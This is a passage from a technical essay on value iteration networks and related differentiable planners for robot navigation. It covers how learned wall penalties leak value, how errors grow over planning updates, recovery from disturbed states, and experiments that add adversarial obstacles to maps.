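Tamar and colleagues' general formulation lets the movement rule depend on the observed map, but their grid experiments used a fixed rule, which can send values through walls. They were aware of this and remark in a footnote that the network still planned successful routes by shaping the rewards. Whether that is enough depends on how the penalty for crossing a wall compares with the length of the detour around it.

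### The price of a wall

Suppose the free route from the robot to its goal costs 10, at 1 per step and without discounting. A straight line to the goal takes only 6 steps but crosses one wall cell. If the reward map adds a penalty of 3 for entering that cell, the line costs 9, and the network sends the robot into the wall. With a penalty of 5 the line costs 11, and the free route wins by 1. In general, if the free route costs $D$, the line costs $L$ before the penalty, and the penalty is $p$, the free route wins only if

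$$p > D - L, \qquad\text{with a margin of}\qquad p-(D-L).$$

In the example, the free route is better than the route through the wall by a margin of only 1, so small perception errors can reverse the choice. This happens if the network treats the wall as a little less solid and assigns it a penalty of slightly under 4 instead of 5. It also happens if the reward map overstates the penalty for each cell on the free route by 0.11, because ten such errors add up to 1.1.

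This second kind of error would not change an exact planner's route. An exact planner treats the wall as impassable, so it takes the only free route whether the total penalty for that route appears to be 10 or 11.1. In a VIN, small errors on open floor far from the wall can send the robot into it.

The penalty also has to be larger for a robot that starts closer to the wall. Suppose the wall is the fourth cell on the line, and a robot just in front of it can get out only by going back past the start. Its free route takes 13 steps, while the line takes 3 more steps plus the penalty. With a penalty of 5, the line totals 8, so the robot drives into the wall, even though the same network chose correctly from the original starting point. The penalty has to exceed 10 to prevent this.

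### Longer detours need larger penalties

*Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli et al.) argues that this is why planners trained on small maps fail on large ones. On a map of fixed size, the longest possible detour is known, so training can set a penalty large enough to outweigh it. On a larger map the detours are longer, and the same penalty may be too small.

The penalty needed to stop a plan from crossing a long wall grows linearly with the width of the map. Suppose a wall runs across an $n \times n$ map with a gap at one end, and the robot and the goal are on opposite sides of it at the other end, two steps apart. With diagonal moves, the way round takes about $2(n-1)$ steps, so the penalty must exceed $2n-4$ step costs. That is 12 on an 8×8 map, 52 on a 28×28 map and 124 on a 64×64 map. A network that had learned a penalty of 13 would plan a route around the wall on the 8×8 map, but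 through it on the other two.

Discounting limits how large the wall penalty needs to be. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step cost of 0.01 and a goal worth 1, no free route can be worth less than −1, however long it is, and nothing behind a wall can be worth more than 1. A penalty of 2 is therefore enough on a map of any size. But on the 8×8 map above, a penalty of 0.23 already gives the right move. Training on maps of that size can therefore leave the penalty far below 2, because the network may make no errors that would push it higher.

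A designer also can't simply make the wall penalty enormous. The learned filters may be slightly blurred, so that a step forward also puts some weight on the cells to either side. If that weight is 1% per side and the wall penalty is 52, each step along a corridor one cell wide incurs an extra penalty of 1.04, which roughly doubles the total penalty for taking the corridor. The network may then avoid narrow passages that are safe.

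### A test in every state of a maze

Shu Ishida and João Henriques tested for this weakness in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*. They trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and then checked, in each state, whether it scored every move onto a free cell higher than every move into a wall. The VIN failed this check in 24.6% of states, while their own model, CALVIN, failed in 1.6%.

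Ishida and Henriques call the VIN's 24.6% an unacceptably high chance of collisions, which overstates the risk. The robot takes only the highest-scoring move, but a state can fail the test even when that move is legal, because some useless legal move, such as a step away from the goal, scores below a step into a wall. The robot would therefore choose a collision in at most 24.6% of states, and probably in far fewer. Still, with error-free maps, the learned penalty did not score walls below open floor in a quarter of the states.

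They also found that the VIN's robot often stopped moving. The wall example shows how a leak can cause this. With a penalty of 3, the robot's cell in front of the wall appears to be 6 away from the goal (three steps plus the penalty), and the cell behind it appears to be 7 away. Every cell the robot can enter looks worse than the one it is in, so the values have a false local maximum there, and a robot that moves towards higher values gets stuck. In one of the mazes that Ishida and Henriques plot, the robot is trapped beside such a maximum. In another, where the robot had to turn before it could move sideways, it ended up switching between two orientations after 57 steps, and some of the higher values on the map lay inside obstacles.

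### How CALVIN blocks a move

CALVIN, short for Collision Avoidance Long-term Value Iteration Network, splits the movement rule in two. A motion filter $\hat P(s'-s\mid a)$ describes where action $a$ takes the robot when nothing is in the way, and it is the same in every cell. A second quantity, the availability $A(s,a)$, is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the map for each cell and each action. An action that is not available leads to a failure state $F$, where the run ends:

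$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}1-A(s,a) & \text{if } s'=F\\[2pt] A(s,a)\,\hat P(s'-s\mid a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Putting this into the value-iteration update gives the score of a move as

$$Q(s,a)=\big(1-A(s,a)\big)R_F+A(s,a)\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'-s\mid a)\Big(\hat R(a,s'-s)+\gamma V(s')\Big),$$

where $R_F$ is a single learned reward for failing and $\hat R$ is the reward for an ordinary step. (A separate "done" action, which the robot must take at the target, earns the reward for success and has no future value.)

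The availability multiplies everything that comes from the next cell. If it is 0, the score is $R_F$, whatever lies behind the wall. If it is 0.02, only 2% of the value gets through. A VIN instead subtracts a fixed penalty, which a sufficiently valuable shortcut always outweighs.

Part of the old problem remains in the choice of $R_F$. Failing ends the run, so no further step penalties accrue. $R_F$ therefore has to be worse than the total penalty for the longest legal detour, or the network will assign a higher value to failing than to taking that detour.

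The network computes the availability as

$$A(s,a)=\sigma\big(A_{\text{logit}}(s,a)-A_{\text{thresh}}(s)\big),$$

in which $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1. It predicts both terms from the map. No one labels the walls for it. An extra term in the training loss pushes $A_{\text{logit}}$ to match the moves in the example routes, and because those routes never enter a wall, moves into walls get low scores. Another term trains the motion filter on the displacements seen in the same routes. In mazes that the robot could see only in part, CALVIN succeeded in 92.2% of runs with all the loss terms, 84.1% without the availability term and 8.3% without the motion term. So the blocking depends on the network first learning what an unobstructed move does.

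Ishida and Henriques compared CALVIN with a VIN and with the GPPN from *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018). The GPPN replaces the VIN's maximum with an LSTM, a recurrent network unit. The success rates on unseen environments were as follows.

| Environment | VIN | GPPN | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15×15 maze, fully visible | 77.5% | 96.6% | 99.7% |
| Maze revealed as the robot moves | 1.7% | 11.3% | 92.2% |
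| The same, with a robot that must turn | 15.2% | 28.5% | 93.7% |
| Small 3D maze, noisy motion | 90.3% | 91.3% | 97.7% |
| Large 3D maze, noisy motion | 41.2% | 33.3% | 69.2% |
| Photographs of real rooms | 45.0% | 44.0% | 47.6% |

CALVIN's lead comes only partly from blocking walls. The figures for the 2D mazes come from training with a loss that gives more weight to steps near the target. With the ordinary loss, CALVIN's success in the gradually revealed mazes falls from 92.2% to 48.0%, although the VIN and GPPN stay below 12% with either loss. The VIN's 77.5% is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 26.6 points, so some runs did far better than others. The difference in the real rooms is too small to mean much, because the validation set has only three indoor scenes.

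In the 3D mazes, Gaussian noise disturbed every movement and turn. CALVIN's filter for moving forward learned to spread its weight over the cells where the robot might end up, much as transition probabilities do in a textbook planner. The noise tests planning when the outcome of a move is uncertain, but it doesn't put false readings on the map.

### Other ways to stop value at a wall

The designs in *Value Propagation Networks* give each cell a propagation number $p$ between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the map. Value from neighbouring cells passes through a cell when $p$ is near 1 and is blocked when $p$ is near 0. In the first version, VProp, each cell also has a reward for entering and a penalty for leaving. A network can therefore still represent an obstacle as a cell with high propagation and a large penalty, and it may learn to do so when trained on maps of limited size.

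The second version, MVProp, removes the option by propagating only positive rewards. Its update is

$$v(s)\leftarrow\max\Big(v(s),\;\max_{s'}\big[p(s)\,v(s')+(1-p(s))\,r(s)\big]\Big),$$

where $s'$ runs over the neighbouring cells and $r(s)$ is the cell's own reward. Away from the goal, where $r$ is close to 0, a cell's value is simply $p$ times that of its best neighbour.

Nardelli and colleagues trained both versions and a VIN by reinforcement learning, five times each.

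| Map | VIN | VProp | MVProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16, from the original VIN dataset | 63.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 32×32 | 15.6% | 68.8% | 100% |
| 64×64 | 4.0% | 53.2% | 100% |

VProp's results on the two larger sizes varied widely between training runs, with 90% intervals of about 27 and 32 points either side of the average. MVProp's results did not vary this much. We would expect this difference if some VProp runs learned penalties and others learned to block, but the success rates alone do not prove it. The VIN figures partly reflect the training method. On 16×16 maps, Tamar and colleagues themselves reached 82.5% with reinforcement learning, compared with 99.3% with imitation learning.

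Even in MVProp, a wall blocks value completely only if its $p$ is exactly 0, which a sigmoid never reaches. If open floor has $p = 0.95$ and a wall cell has $p = 0.05$, crossing the wall reduces the value as much as 58 steps on open floor, so the robot would still go through the wall if the detour were long enough. With $p = 0.001$, the equivalent is 135 steps. The maps behind the 100% result had obstacles scattered over 30% of the area, and probably few of them forced detours that long. A maze would be a harder test of whether the walls block value.

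In *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning*, Nie, Gao and colleagues (2021) fix the reward map in advance. In their 2D mazes, the reward is +10 for the goal and −0.5 for every other cell, so the reward map contains no information about obstacles. A small network, the capability module, takes a 3×3 patch of the environment map around each cell and predicts the probability that each action will move the robot to each nearby cell. They train it on random walks, using the robot's actual next position as the correct answer.

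If a step into a wall leaves the robot where it was, the module can learn that outcome. The value of the blocked move is then one step cost plus the discounted value of the robot's current cell. This sum includes no value from the other side of the wall, so the module doesn't need a large penalty to cancel one out.

Nie and colleagues' Capability Iteration Network reached the goal from 99.9% of states in 8×8 mazes and 99.1% in 45×45 mazes, while the VIN's success rate fell from 99.3% to 72.1%. On terrain maps, where the robot can step to a neighbouring cell only if the difference in height is below a limit, the Capability Iteration Network's success rate fell from 96.5% to 87.6% over the same range of sizes. This is probably because height differences close to the limit are hard to classify, and a longer route crosses more of them. Nie and colleagues also used the network's plans on a real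 six-legged robot, but give no success rate.

The comparison makes their design look somewhat better than it is. For both sets of maps, they trained the capability module separately on examples of individual moves, which show directly what happens at a wall. The VIN had to infer this from the moves of an expert that never touched a wall.

Wang and colleagues' deep successor to the VIN likewise computes each cell's movement filter from the 3×3 patch around it, which takes 81 weights per action instead of 9. It keeps a learned reward map, so it can combine a blocked move with a penalty. A softmax makes the weights in each filter positive and sum to one. Wang and colleagues added the softmax to keep training stable, but it also prevents any blocked direction from getting a weight of exactly 0.

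### When the obstacle is false

Blocking a cell completely is right if the obstacle is real, but if the obstacle is a false reading, the block can do more damage than a penalty would.

In the earlier example, the free route took 10 steps. If the map wrongly shows an obstacle in a corridor on that route, and the only other route takes 30 steps, a VIN with a penalty of 5 counts the corridor route as 15 steps and chooses it. The robot reaches the goal in 10 steps, while a planner that treats obstacles as impassable takes the 30-step route. The VIN does better by luck, because with the same penalty it would send the robot straight into a crate that really stood in the corridor.

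The size of the penalty should depend on how reliable the map is. Let $q$ be the probability that a cell marked as an obstacle really is one, and $C$ the cost of driving into it. Trying the corridor costs $10 + qC$ on average, so the detour is better if $qC$ exceeds 20. If a collision costs 100, the corridor is better only if the marking is wrong more than four times out of five.

CALVIN's equation can express this trade-off if the availability $A$ is the probability that the move will succeed, because $(1-A)R_F$ is then the probability of a collision multiplied by its penalty. But training on correct maps does not teach the network to estimate this probability. If every marked obstacle in the training data is real, the best estimate of $A$ is near 0 for all of them, and the network will give the same estimate for a false obstacle that looks like the real ones.

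If there is no way round, a perfect block stops the goal's value from reaching the robot. An exact search would then report that no route exists, but a network still outputs a move, chosen from scores that contain no information about the goal. A slight leak may even help here, because the values on the robot's side would still rise towards the corridor.

Two features of CALVIN offer some protection against map errors. It replans after every step using the robot's new observations, and in the 3D environments it averages the camera features that fall into each map cell over many frames. Averaging dilutes a phantom obstacle that appears in a single frame, but not one that a faulty sensor produces in every frame.

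The closest thing to evidence on this fragility is a side experiment in which Ishida and Henriques replaced that averaging stage with a simpler network that converts each camera image into a map. In small 3D mazes, the VIN dropped only from 90.3% to 89.4%, while CALVIN dropped from 97.7% to 75.2%. In large mazes, the VIN dropped to 0.6% and CALVIN to 8.6%. These results fit the idea that a planner with hard blocks needs a better map. But the experiment does not separate false obstacles from missed ones. The map-making network and the planner were also trained together, so the drop may have come from training rather than from errors at test time.

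The Mars experiment by Tamar and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained a classifier to find obstacles in overhead images, then ran a planner on the resulting maps, which contained errors. The planner reached the goal in 90.3% of runs, compared with 84.8% for the VIN, which used the same images. Unlike the VIN, however, the classifier was trained on correct obstacle labels.

None of these experiments deliberately changed a cell on the map while leaving the world as it was. They went beyond correct, fixed grids in other ways:

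| Design | Further conditions in the tests |
|---|---|
| VIN | Obstacles inferred from overhead images |
| VProp and MVProp | Moving obstacles, shown correctly on the map; imprecise moves in the game StarCraft |
| CALVIN | Partly seen mazes; noisy motion; photographs of real rooms |
| Capability Iteration Network | Terrain with continuous heights; a laser-scanned map on a real robot |
| Wang and colleagues' network | First-person images from the game simulator ViZDoom |

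The moving obstacles were real changes in the environment, and the planner received their new positions before every step. Some drifted at random, some fell across the map and some chased the robot. After training on 8×8 maps, MVProp handled them on 32×32 maps and did much better than the VIN, which shows that it can respond to real obstacles. Ishida and Henriques assume that the robot's position and the depth of each pixel are known, and leave the effect of sensor drift to future work.

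## Whether more planning steps remove or enlarge an error

In exact value iteration, further updates shrink an error in the starting values, while the value error caused by a wrong map settles at a limit. A VIN has neither guarantee, because the weights of its updates are learned and may enlarge errors. The designer must also fix the iteration count $K$ in advance, and a count that is too low causes failures even on a perfect map.

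### Choosing the number of updates

With 3×3 filters, value moves one cell per update, so $K$ must be at least the number of steps to the goal. If $K$ is smaller, the scores at the robot's cell depend only on nearby rewards and any value that has leaked through walls.

*Gated Path Planning Networks* tests ordinary value iteration stopped after 20 updates. In 15×15 mazes, the algorithm found an optimal route from 94.2% of the cells, or 85.1% for a robot for which each turn also takes a step. It probably failed in the other cases because some cells are more than 20 steps from the goal, and turns add to the count.

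A VIN with 3×3 filters showed the same dependence up to 20 updates. It found optimal routes from 55.6% of cells with 5 updates, 79.0% with 10, 91.3% with 15 and 93.4% with 20, but only 71.2% with 30. The researchers trained a separate network for each count, so the drop shows that the longer network was harder to train, not that extra updates spoil a finished plan.

Average scores can hide a $K$ that is too small, because most cells in a small maze are close to the goal. Wang and colleagues sorted their results by route length and found that the VIN's success rate in 15×15 mazes was zero for routes of more than 30 steps.

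Map errors are a further reason to choose a large $K$. Suppose a VIN with $K = 36$ updates plans a 30-step route, and a phantom obstacle then blocks it, leaving only a 50-step detour. An exact planner takes the detour. In the VIN, the goal's value cannot travel 50 steps in 36 updates, so the only value that reaches the robot comes through the obstacle, and the network may steer the robot straight at it. $K$ therefore has to be at least as large as the number of steps in the longest detour that a changed map could require, which may be much longer than any route in the training maps.

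Because all the updates share their weights, a network trained with a small $K$ can also run more updates after training. But its final layer was trained on the channel scores after exactly $K$ updates. If the values are still growing at that point, further updates produce scores that differ in size from those in training.

### The gain of a learned update

Whether extra updates shrink or enlarge an error depends on the filters that the network applies to its current values. The gain is the largest factor by which one update can multiply an error already present in those values:

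$$L = \max_a \sum_\delta \big|W^V_{a,\delta}\big|$$

$L$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any action channel's value filter. The sum uses absolute values because a negative weight passes on an error just as strongly as a positive one of the same size, with the sign reversed. In exact value iteration, the weights are the transition probabilities times the discount factor, so $L=\gamma$, which is below 1. In a trained filter, the sum can exceed 1. For example, weights of 0.95 on the intended cell and 0.05 on each of the two cells beside it add up to 1.05.

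The bound on the total error is the one for exact value iteration with $L$ in place of $\gamma$. If a wrong reward map shifts each channel's score by at most $\varepsilon$ in every update and the starting values are correct, the largest value error $e_n$ after $n$ updates satisfies

$$e_{n+1} \le L\,e_n + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_K \le \varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{K-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^K-1}{L-1}.$$

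If $L$ is exactly 1, the sum is $K\varepsilon$. The factor that multiplies $\varepsilon$ comes to the following:

| Updates $K$ | $L=0.95$ | $L=1$ | $L=1.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.8 | 20 | 33 |
| 36 | 16.8 | 36 | 96 |
| 200 | 20 | 200 | 346,000 |

The values in the three columns are similar after 20 updates but not after 200. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the best two moves differ in score by 0.05. The network still picks the best move if each score is wrong by less than 0.025. After 20 updates, the bound guarantees errors this small for gains of 0.95 and 1, but not for 1.05. After 200, it guarantees them only for 0.95.

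These are worst cases, not measurements of a trained network. The bound is reached only if the maximum comes from the channel with the largest gain in every cell along the way and the errors line up with the signs of that channel's weights. In practice, the maximum comes from different channels in different cells, and it may never come from the one with the largest gain.

The correct values can grow as fast as the error, as in exact value iteration. A gain of 1.05 works like a discount factor of 1.05, so a reward counts for 5% more with each step it is delayed. The growth does harm when the error grows faster than the differences between the moves' values. A large gain therefore doesn't prove that a network will fail, but it is a reason to test the network with altered maps.

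The gain also limits how strongly the network can learn from long routes. Training sends a correction signal (the gradient) back through the same value filters, and each update multiplies the signal's total size by at most the gain, $L$. After 200 updates, at most 0.004% of the signal remains if the gain is 0.95, while with a gain of 1.05 the signal may become 17,000 times larger. Researchers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients. A gain well below 1 makes old errors fade quickly, but it also makes long routes hard to learn.

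### What the deeper planners fixed

Most work on longer planning has dealt with this training problem. In the Gated Path Planning Network (GPPN), each map cell has an LSTM with a memory. At each step, the network computes gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the memory to keep and how much new information to add. The LSTM's outputs lie between −1 and 1, so no output can be off by more than 2, although a smaller error could still change the move.

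The gates made training more reliable. Over three training runs per setting, the standard deviation of the scores was at most 0.2 percentage points for the GPPN but reached 1.5 for the VIN. In 15×15 mazes with four possible moves, the GPPN found optimal routes from 99.2% of cells and the VIN from 93.9%, each with its best settings.

The GPPN also worked with larger filters, which need fewer updates because an 11×11 filter moves information five cells at a time. With only five updates, the GPPN reached 93.0%. The VIN did badly with such filters. For the robot that had to turn, the VIN's score fell from 87.9% with 5 updates to 22.3% with 20, and training diverged with 30. One possible reason is the gain. An 11×11 filter has 121 weights per channel instead of nine, so even small weights can add up to more than 1. A large filter can also take value directly from a cell behind a wall, bypassing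 the wall cell's penalty.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, kept value iteration and added shortcuts for the gradient. Their Highway VIN groups its updates into blocks. Each block starts with an ordinary update, then runs a few more in several parallel branches. During training, the branches sometimes follow a random action instead of the best one, which spreads the gradient over more of the map. A filter gate discards a branch's value wherever it is lower than the value from the ordinary update, and skip connections carry the results to the end of the block.

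The underlying algorithm, highway value iteration, provably converges to the same optimal values as ordinary value iteration for any map it receives. If the map is wrong, both therefore converge to the same wrong values.

The deepest of these networks is the Dynamic Transition VIN, which Wang and colleagues scaled to 5,000 layers. Its central idea is to use a separate movement filter for every cell. *Gated Path Planning Networks* had already tried this in a variant called Hyper-VIN, which averaged 75.1% optimal routes over seven training runs, compared with 85.8% for a plain VIN. Hyper-VIN could in principle represent exact value iteration, which scored 94.2%, but training did not find the right weights.

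Two changes made such filters trainable. The first is a softmax that makes each filter's weights positive and sum to one. Without it, a 600-layer version failed on every task because its gradients exploded. Gradients passed back through the values can grow exponentially only if the gain exceeds 1, so this failure is indirect evidence that unconstrained training can produce filters with a gain above 1.

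The second change is a training penalty that Wang and colleagues call the adaptive highway loss. It applies to the network's output at every tenth update once the number of updates reaches the length of the shortest route. This shortens the gradient's path back through the network and trains the network to keep giving the right move after the goal's value has reached the start. When they applied the penalty to every layer regardless of route length, the results were worse than with no extra penalty. The method needs the shortest route's length only during training.

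Wang and colleagues compared the designs at their best depths:

| Maze and shortest route | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | Dynamic Transition VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35×35, up to 100 steps | 68.4% | 95.7% | 90.7% | 100% |
| 35×35, 100–200 | 0% | 0.4% | 65.5% | 99.99% |
| 35×35, 200–300 | 0% | 0% | 54.4% | 99.8% |
| 100×100, up to 600 | 45.1% | 75.7% | 69.1% | 99.98% |
| 100×100, 600–1,200 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
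| 100×100, 1,200–1,800 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |

In the largest mazes, the older designs did best with 600 layers, and the new one used 5,000. With 3×3 filters, 600 updates cannot carry the goal's value 1,200 steps, so some of the zeros say little about how well those designs plan. But simply adding layers did not help, because the VIN and the Highway VIN did no better with 5,000 than with 600. (The GPPN needed too much memory for a test at that depth.)

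The maps in this comparison were correct, so the table measures training and reach, not robustness to map errors. The softmax limits how errors spread because, away from the edges of the map, it holds the gain at 1. An error in the values therefore cannot grow exponentially, but it need not shrink either. For a constant reward error of $\varepsilon$, the bound is $K\varepsilon$, which is $5{,}000\varepsilon$ in the deepest network.

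The gain also doesn't measure the most direct effect of a wrong cell in this design. Because the network computes its filters from 3×3 patches of the map, one wrong cell can alter the filters of nine cells. If the map is missing a wall, a filter may shift its weight from a cell with value 1 to a cell behind the wall with value 5. That adds an error of 4 in a single update, however small the gain is.

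Experiments in the game simulator ViZDoom come closer to testing this, because a separate network predicts the maze from first-person images and sometimes gets it wrong. In both *Gated Path Planning Networks* and the later work by Wang and colleagues, success fell when the predicted maps contained errors, though the Dynamic Transition VIN stayed ahead of the others. Neither comparison included an exact planner on the same predicted maps, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the maps and how much from the planners.

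### Coarse maps and fixed points

A planner can also reduce the number of cells in a route instead of adding updates. Tamar and colleagues' hierarchical VIN first plans on a smaller copy of the map. It then enlarges the resulting values and plans again at a finer scale, repeating this until it reaches the original size. If each coarse cell covers 4×4 original cells, a straight route of 100 cells becomes 25 cells, which 25 updates can cover.

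The effect of a map error depends on how the network shrinks the map. If it averages each 4-by-4 block into one coarse cell, one falsely occupied cell adds only a sixteenth of its penalty to the coarse cell. Averaging also weakens real walls, because a wall one cell thick fills only a quarter of the block. If the network instead marks a block as occupied whenever any cell in it is, one false reading blocks all 16 cells and can close a wide doorway. Planning at the finer scale can correct this only if it runs enough updates to restore the route through the doorway.

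A third approach has no fixed $K$. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) studies equilibrium models, which are networks that repeat an update until their internal state stops changing, or use a numerical solver to find such a state. If $x$ is the input, $w$ the weights and $f$ the update, the final state $z^*$ satisfies $z^* = f(x,z^*)$ and is called a fixed point.

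To train such a network, one can differentiate this equation instead of tracing every step. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the state, taken at $z^*$. Then

$$\frac{dz^*}{dw} = J\,\frac{dz^*}{dw} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dz^*}{dw} = (I-J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Training then needs only the final state, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. Cheaper approximations of the inverse work too. Anil and colleagues trained two such models on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 25×25 ones. The model that used the formula solved 100% and the one that used an approximation solved 99.88%.

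Replacing $w$ with $x$ in the formula gives the sensitivity to the map:

$$\frac{dz^*}{dx} = (I-J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

For a value-iteration update with a gain $L$ below 1, the inverse can enlarge an error by a factor of at most $1/(1-L)$. At $L=0.95$ this factor is 20, the limit that the values in the earlier table approach as $K$ grows. Solving for the fixed point is equivalent to running infinitely many updates, so it removes the error from stopping too early but leaves all of the error from the map. If the gain is 1 or more, a fixed point may not exist.

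### Recovery from a disturbed state

Several experiments disturbed recurrent maze solvers in the middle of their computation. Like VINs, these networks repeat one block of layers, but they have no reward map and take no maximum over actions. Their input is a picture of a maze, and their output is a picture with the route marked.

Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained such solvers on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 repetitions. In earlier versions, the answer got worse after too many repetitions, a problem they call overthinking. They made two changes to address this. The first, recall, gives the network the original maze again at every repetition. The second, progressive training, trains it to improve partial solutions from a random point in the computation, so it cannot rely on counting steps.

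Without recall, the networks solved none of the 59×59 test mazes. They solved 82.7% with recall and 97.3% with both changes, using close to 1,000 repetitions. The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel.

While the networks were solving 13×13 mazes, Bansal and colleagues then added random noise to the internal state, replaced the whole state with zeros, or swapped in the state from a different maze after 50 repetitions.

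| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | State from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progressive training only | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recall only | 100% | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Recall and progressive training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network recovered because recall let it rebuild its state from the maze. With both changes, it needed an average of 25.1 repetitions to recover from noise, only about three more than the 22.1 it needed to solve the maze undisturbed.

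A VIN has a form of recall, since it adds the reward map again in every update. The GPPN in the published experiments, which received the map only at the start, had no recall. Its designers dropped the repeated connection because it had not helped much in early trials. This did not lower its scores on clean mazes, but the results of Bansal and colleagues suggest that such a network would recover poorly from a disturbance.

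Anil and colleagues tested whether networks recover from the worst disturbance they could find. They call a network path independent if it ends in the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. To encourage this, they started half of the training examples from random states or varied the number of steps. They then searched for starting states, however far from normal, that would drive a network to a different end state. On 13×13 mazes, accuracy fell from 87% to 0% in a path-dependent network and stayed at 100% in a path-independent one. The search could have missed a harmful start, and ruling that out would require a constraint such as a gain below 1, which their networks lacked.

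### Why a wrong map is different

Anil and colleagues illustrate path independence with the rule $z \leftarrow (z+1)/2$, which converges to 1 from any starting value. Starting from 100, $z$ reaches about 1.1 after ten steps. If the 1 in the rule is a sensor reading and the sensor wrongly reports 1.2, the rule becomes $z \leftarrow (z+1.2)/2$. More steps then bring $z$ closer to the wrong answer, 1.2, from any other starting value, even the correct answer, 1.

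The final state of a path-independent planner also depends only on the map, not on the starting state. The planner can therefore recover from a bad starting state, but if the map is wrong, it will reach the final state for the wrong map. Even if it starts with the correct route, it will replace that route if the wrong map leads to a different one.

Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this, although they were testing for something else. After a network had solved a maze, they moved the end point two steps closer to the start and let the network continue. Networks with recall corrected their answer within a few repetitions. That is the right response if the end point has really moved, but if a faulty sensor had reported the new position, the network would have replaced a correct route with a wrong one just as quickly.

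A settled state is not evidence that the map is right, just as in exact value iteration. The states of the networks with recall changed less and less with each repetition, even when the input was random noise instead of a maze.

A network with recall can recover from a false reading that lasts for only part of the computation, because it can repair its plan once it receives the correct map again. This ability doesn't help an ordinary VIN, which uses the same map for all $K$ updates.

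### More steps on mazes with loops

Path independence and recall do not guarantee that a solver responds correctly when a map changes. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested whether two networks do so, one from Bansal and colleagues and one from Anil and colleagues. Both had been trained only on 9×9 mazes without loops, in which the start was always a dead end.

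Extra steps helped on larger mazes of the same kind. The network from Bansal and colleagues solved every test maze up to 99×99 after 3,000 repetitions, and the other network did nearly as well up to 59×59. But when the start could have more than one open neighbour, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for the first network and to 94% for the second, and more repetitions did not fix this.

Knutson and colleagues also opened walls at random. In a maze without loops, every opened wall creates a loop, so a map that misses a single wall would also contain one. Accuracy fell steeply as the number of openings grew, and the answers from Bansal and colleagues' network no longer changed after 30 repetitions. The altered mazes were correct inputs, and an exact planner would have found the shortest route in each, so the errors came from the networks.

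For the same network, Knutson and colleagues found a likely explanation. Its output matched that of a simple method called dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. The method repeatedly fills in cells that have only one open neighbour, until only the route between start and end is left. In a maze with loops, the loops have no dead ends, so they remain in the answer however long the method runs. Extra steps had helped on large mazes because those mazes needed more filling. On mazes with loops, the network was repeating a procedure that could not give the right answer. (The match is not perfect, since dead-end filling would have coped with starts that were not dead ends.)

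The network from Bansal and colleagues usually did not settle into a fixed state. On 59×59 mazes, its state alternated between two points in 98 of 100 cases, yet with enough repetitions it solved all of its standard test mazes. The network from Anil and colleagues always reached a fixed point but still failed on some of the larger mazes. A rule that stops planning once the state stops changing would therefore usually fail to stop the first network, and would sometimes stop the second at a wrong answer.

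Training on mazes with loops sharply raised overall accuracy when each wall was opened with a probability of 1%, which puts a loop in roughly one 9×9 maze in seven. As the share of openings in training grew, however, the networks became worse at extending their solutions to larger mazes. Knutson and colleagues could no longer match the networks' behaviour to any known algorithm, which makes it harder to predict which altered maps such a network will handle.

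## Experiments that add obstacles to the map

The direct evidence for VINs, as opposed to those maze solvers, comes from two experiments by overlapping teams in 2017 and 2018. Both added obstacles to the map and compared the routes before and after.

### Choosing where to put the obstacle

Liu and colleagues, who made the accumulation claim, ran the 2017 experiment and describe it as the first attempt to interfere with a VIN. They generated 20,000 random 28×28 maps and trained a VIN on half of them, using Tamar and colleagues' published code. For testing, they kept 5,000 maps from the other half, all ones on which the network could reach the goal. Any failure on these maps therefore occurred only after they added obstacles.

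In trial runs, they noticed that an obstacle disturbed the route less the farther away from it it was. Obstacles around the route's turns worked best, and obstacles near the goal seldom changed anything. They built these regularities into a score for every free cell. The distance to the route and the distance to the nearest turn each enter the score through a function that rises from zero to a peak and then decays exponentially, such as

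$$v(d) = d\,e^{-d/\theta}.$$

With $\theta = 2$, this gives 0.61 to a cell next to the route, 0.74 to a cell two steps away and 0.30 to a cell six steps away. Another term raises the scores of cells far from the goal, and its weight is constant because Liu and colleagues considered this regularity the least important. The attack places obstacles at the highest-scoring cells. It needs the map and the network's route, but not the network's weights.

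Obstacles placed by score did much better than randomly placed ones, especially when there were only a few. The success rate rose with the number of obstacles. Liu and colleagues drew the random positions only from selected areas, such as the surroundings of the turns, so the comparison probably understates the advantage over obstacles scattered across the whole map. On one map that they show in detail, four of the five highest-scoring cells changed the route. They concede that the overall success rates were not very high, and explain that the start and the goal were sometimes so close together that hardly any obstacle could matter.

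*Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a survey that shares authors with the attack paper, criticises the attack on two grounds. Its rules summarise which obstacles happened to work, without analysing the algorithm, and nobody tested them on maps larger than 28×28. The lack of analysis matters more here, because the score doesn't depend on the accumulation of errors that was supposed to make the attack work. The score uses an obstacle's distance from the route, the turns and the goal, which could matter for many kinds of planner.

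### An obstacle beside the route

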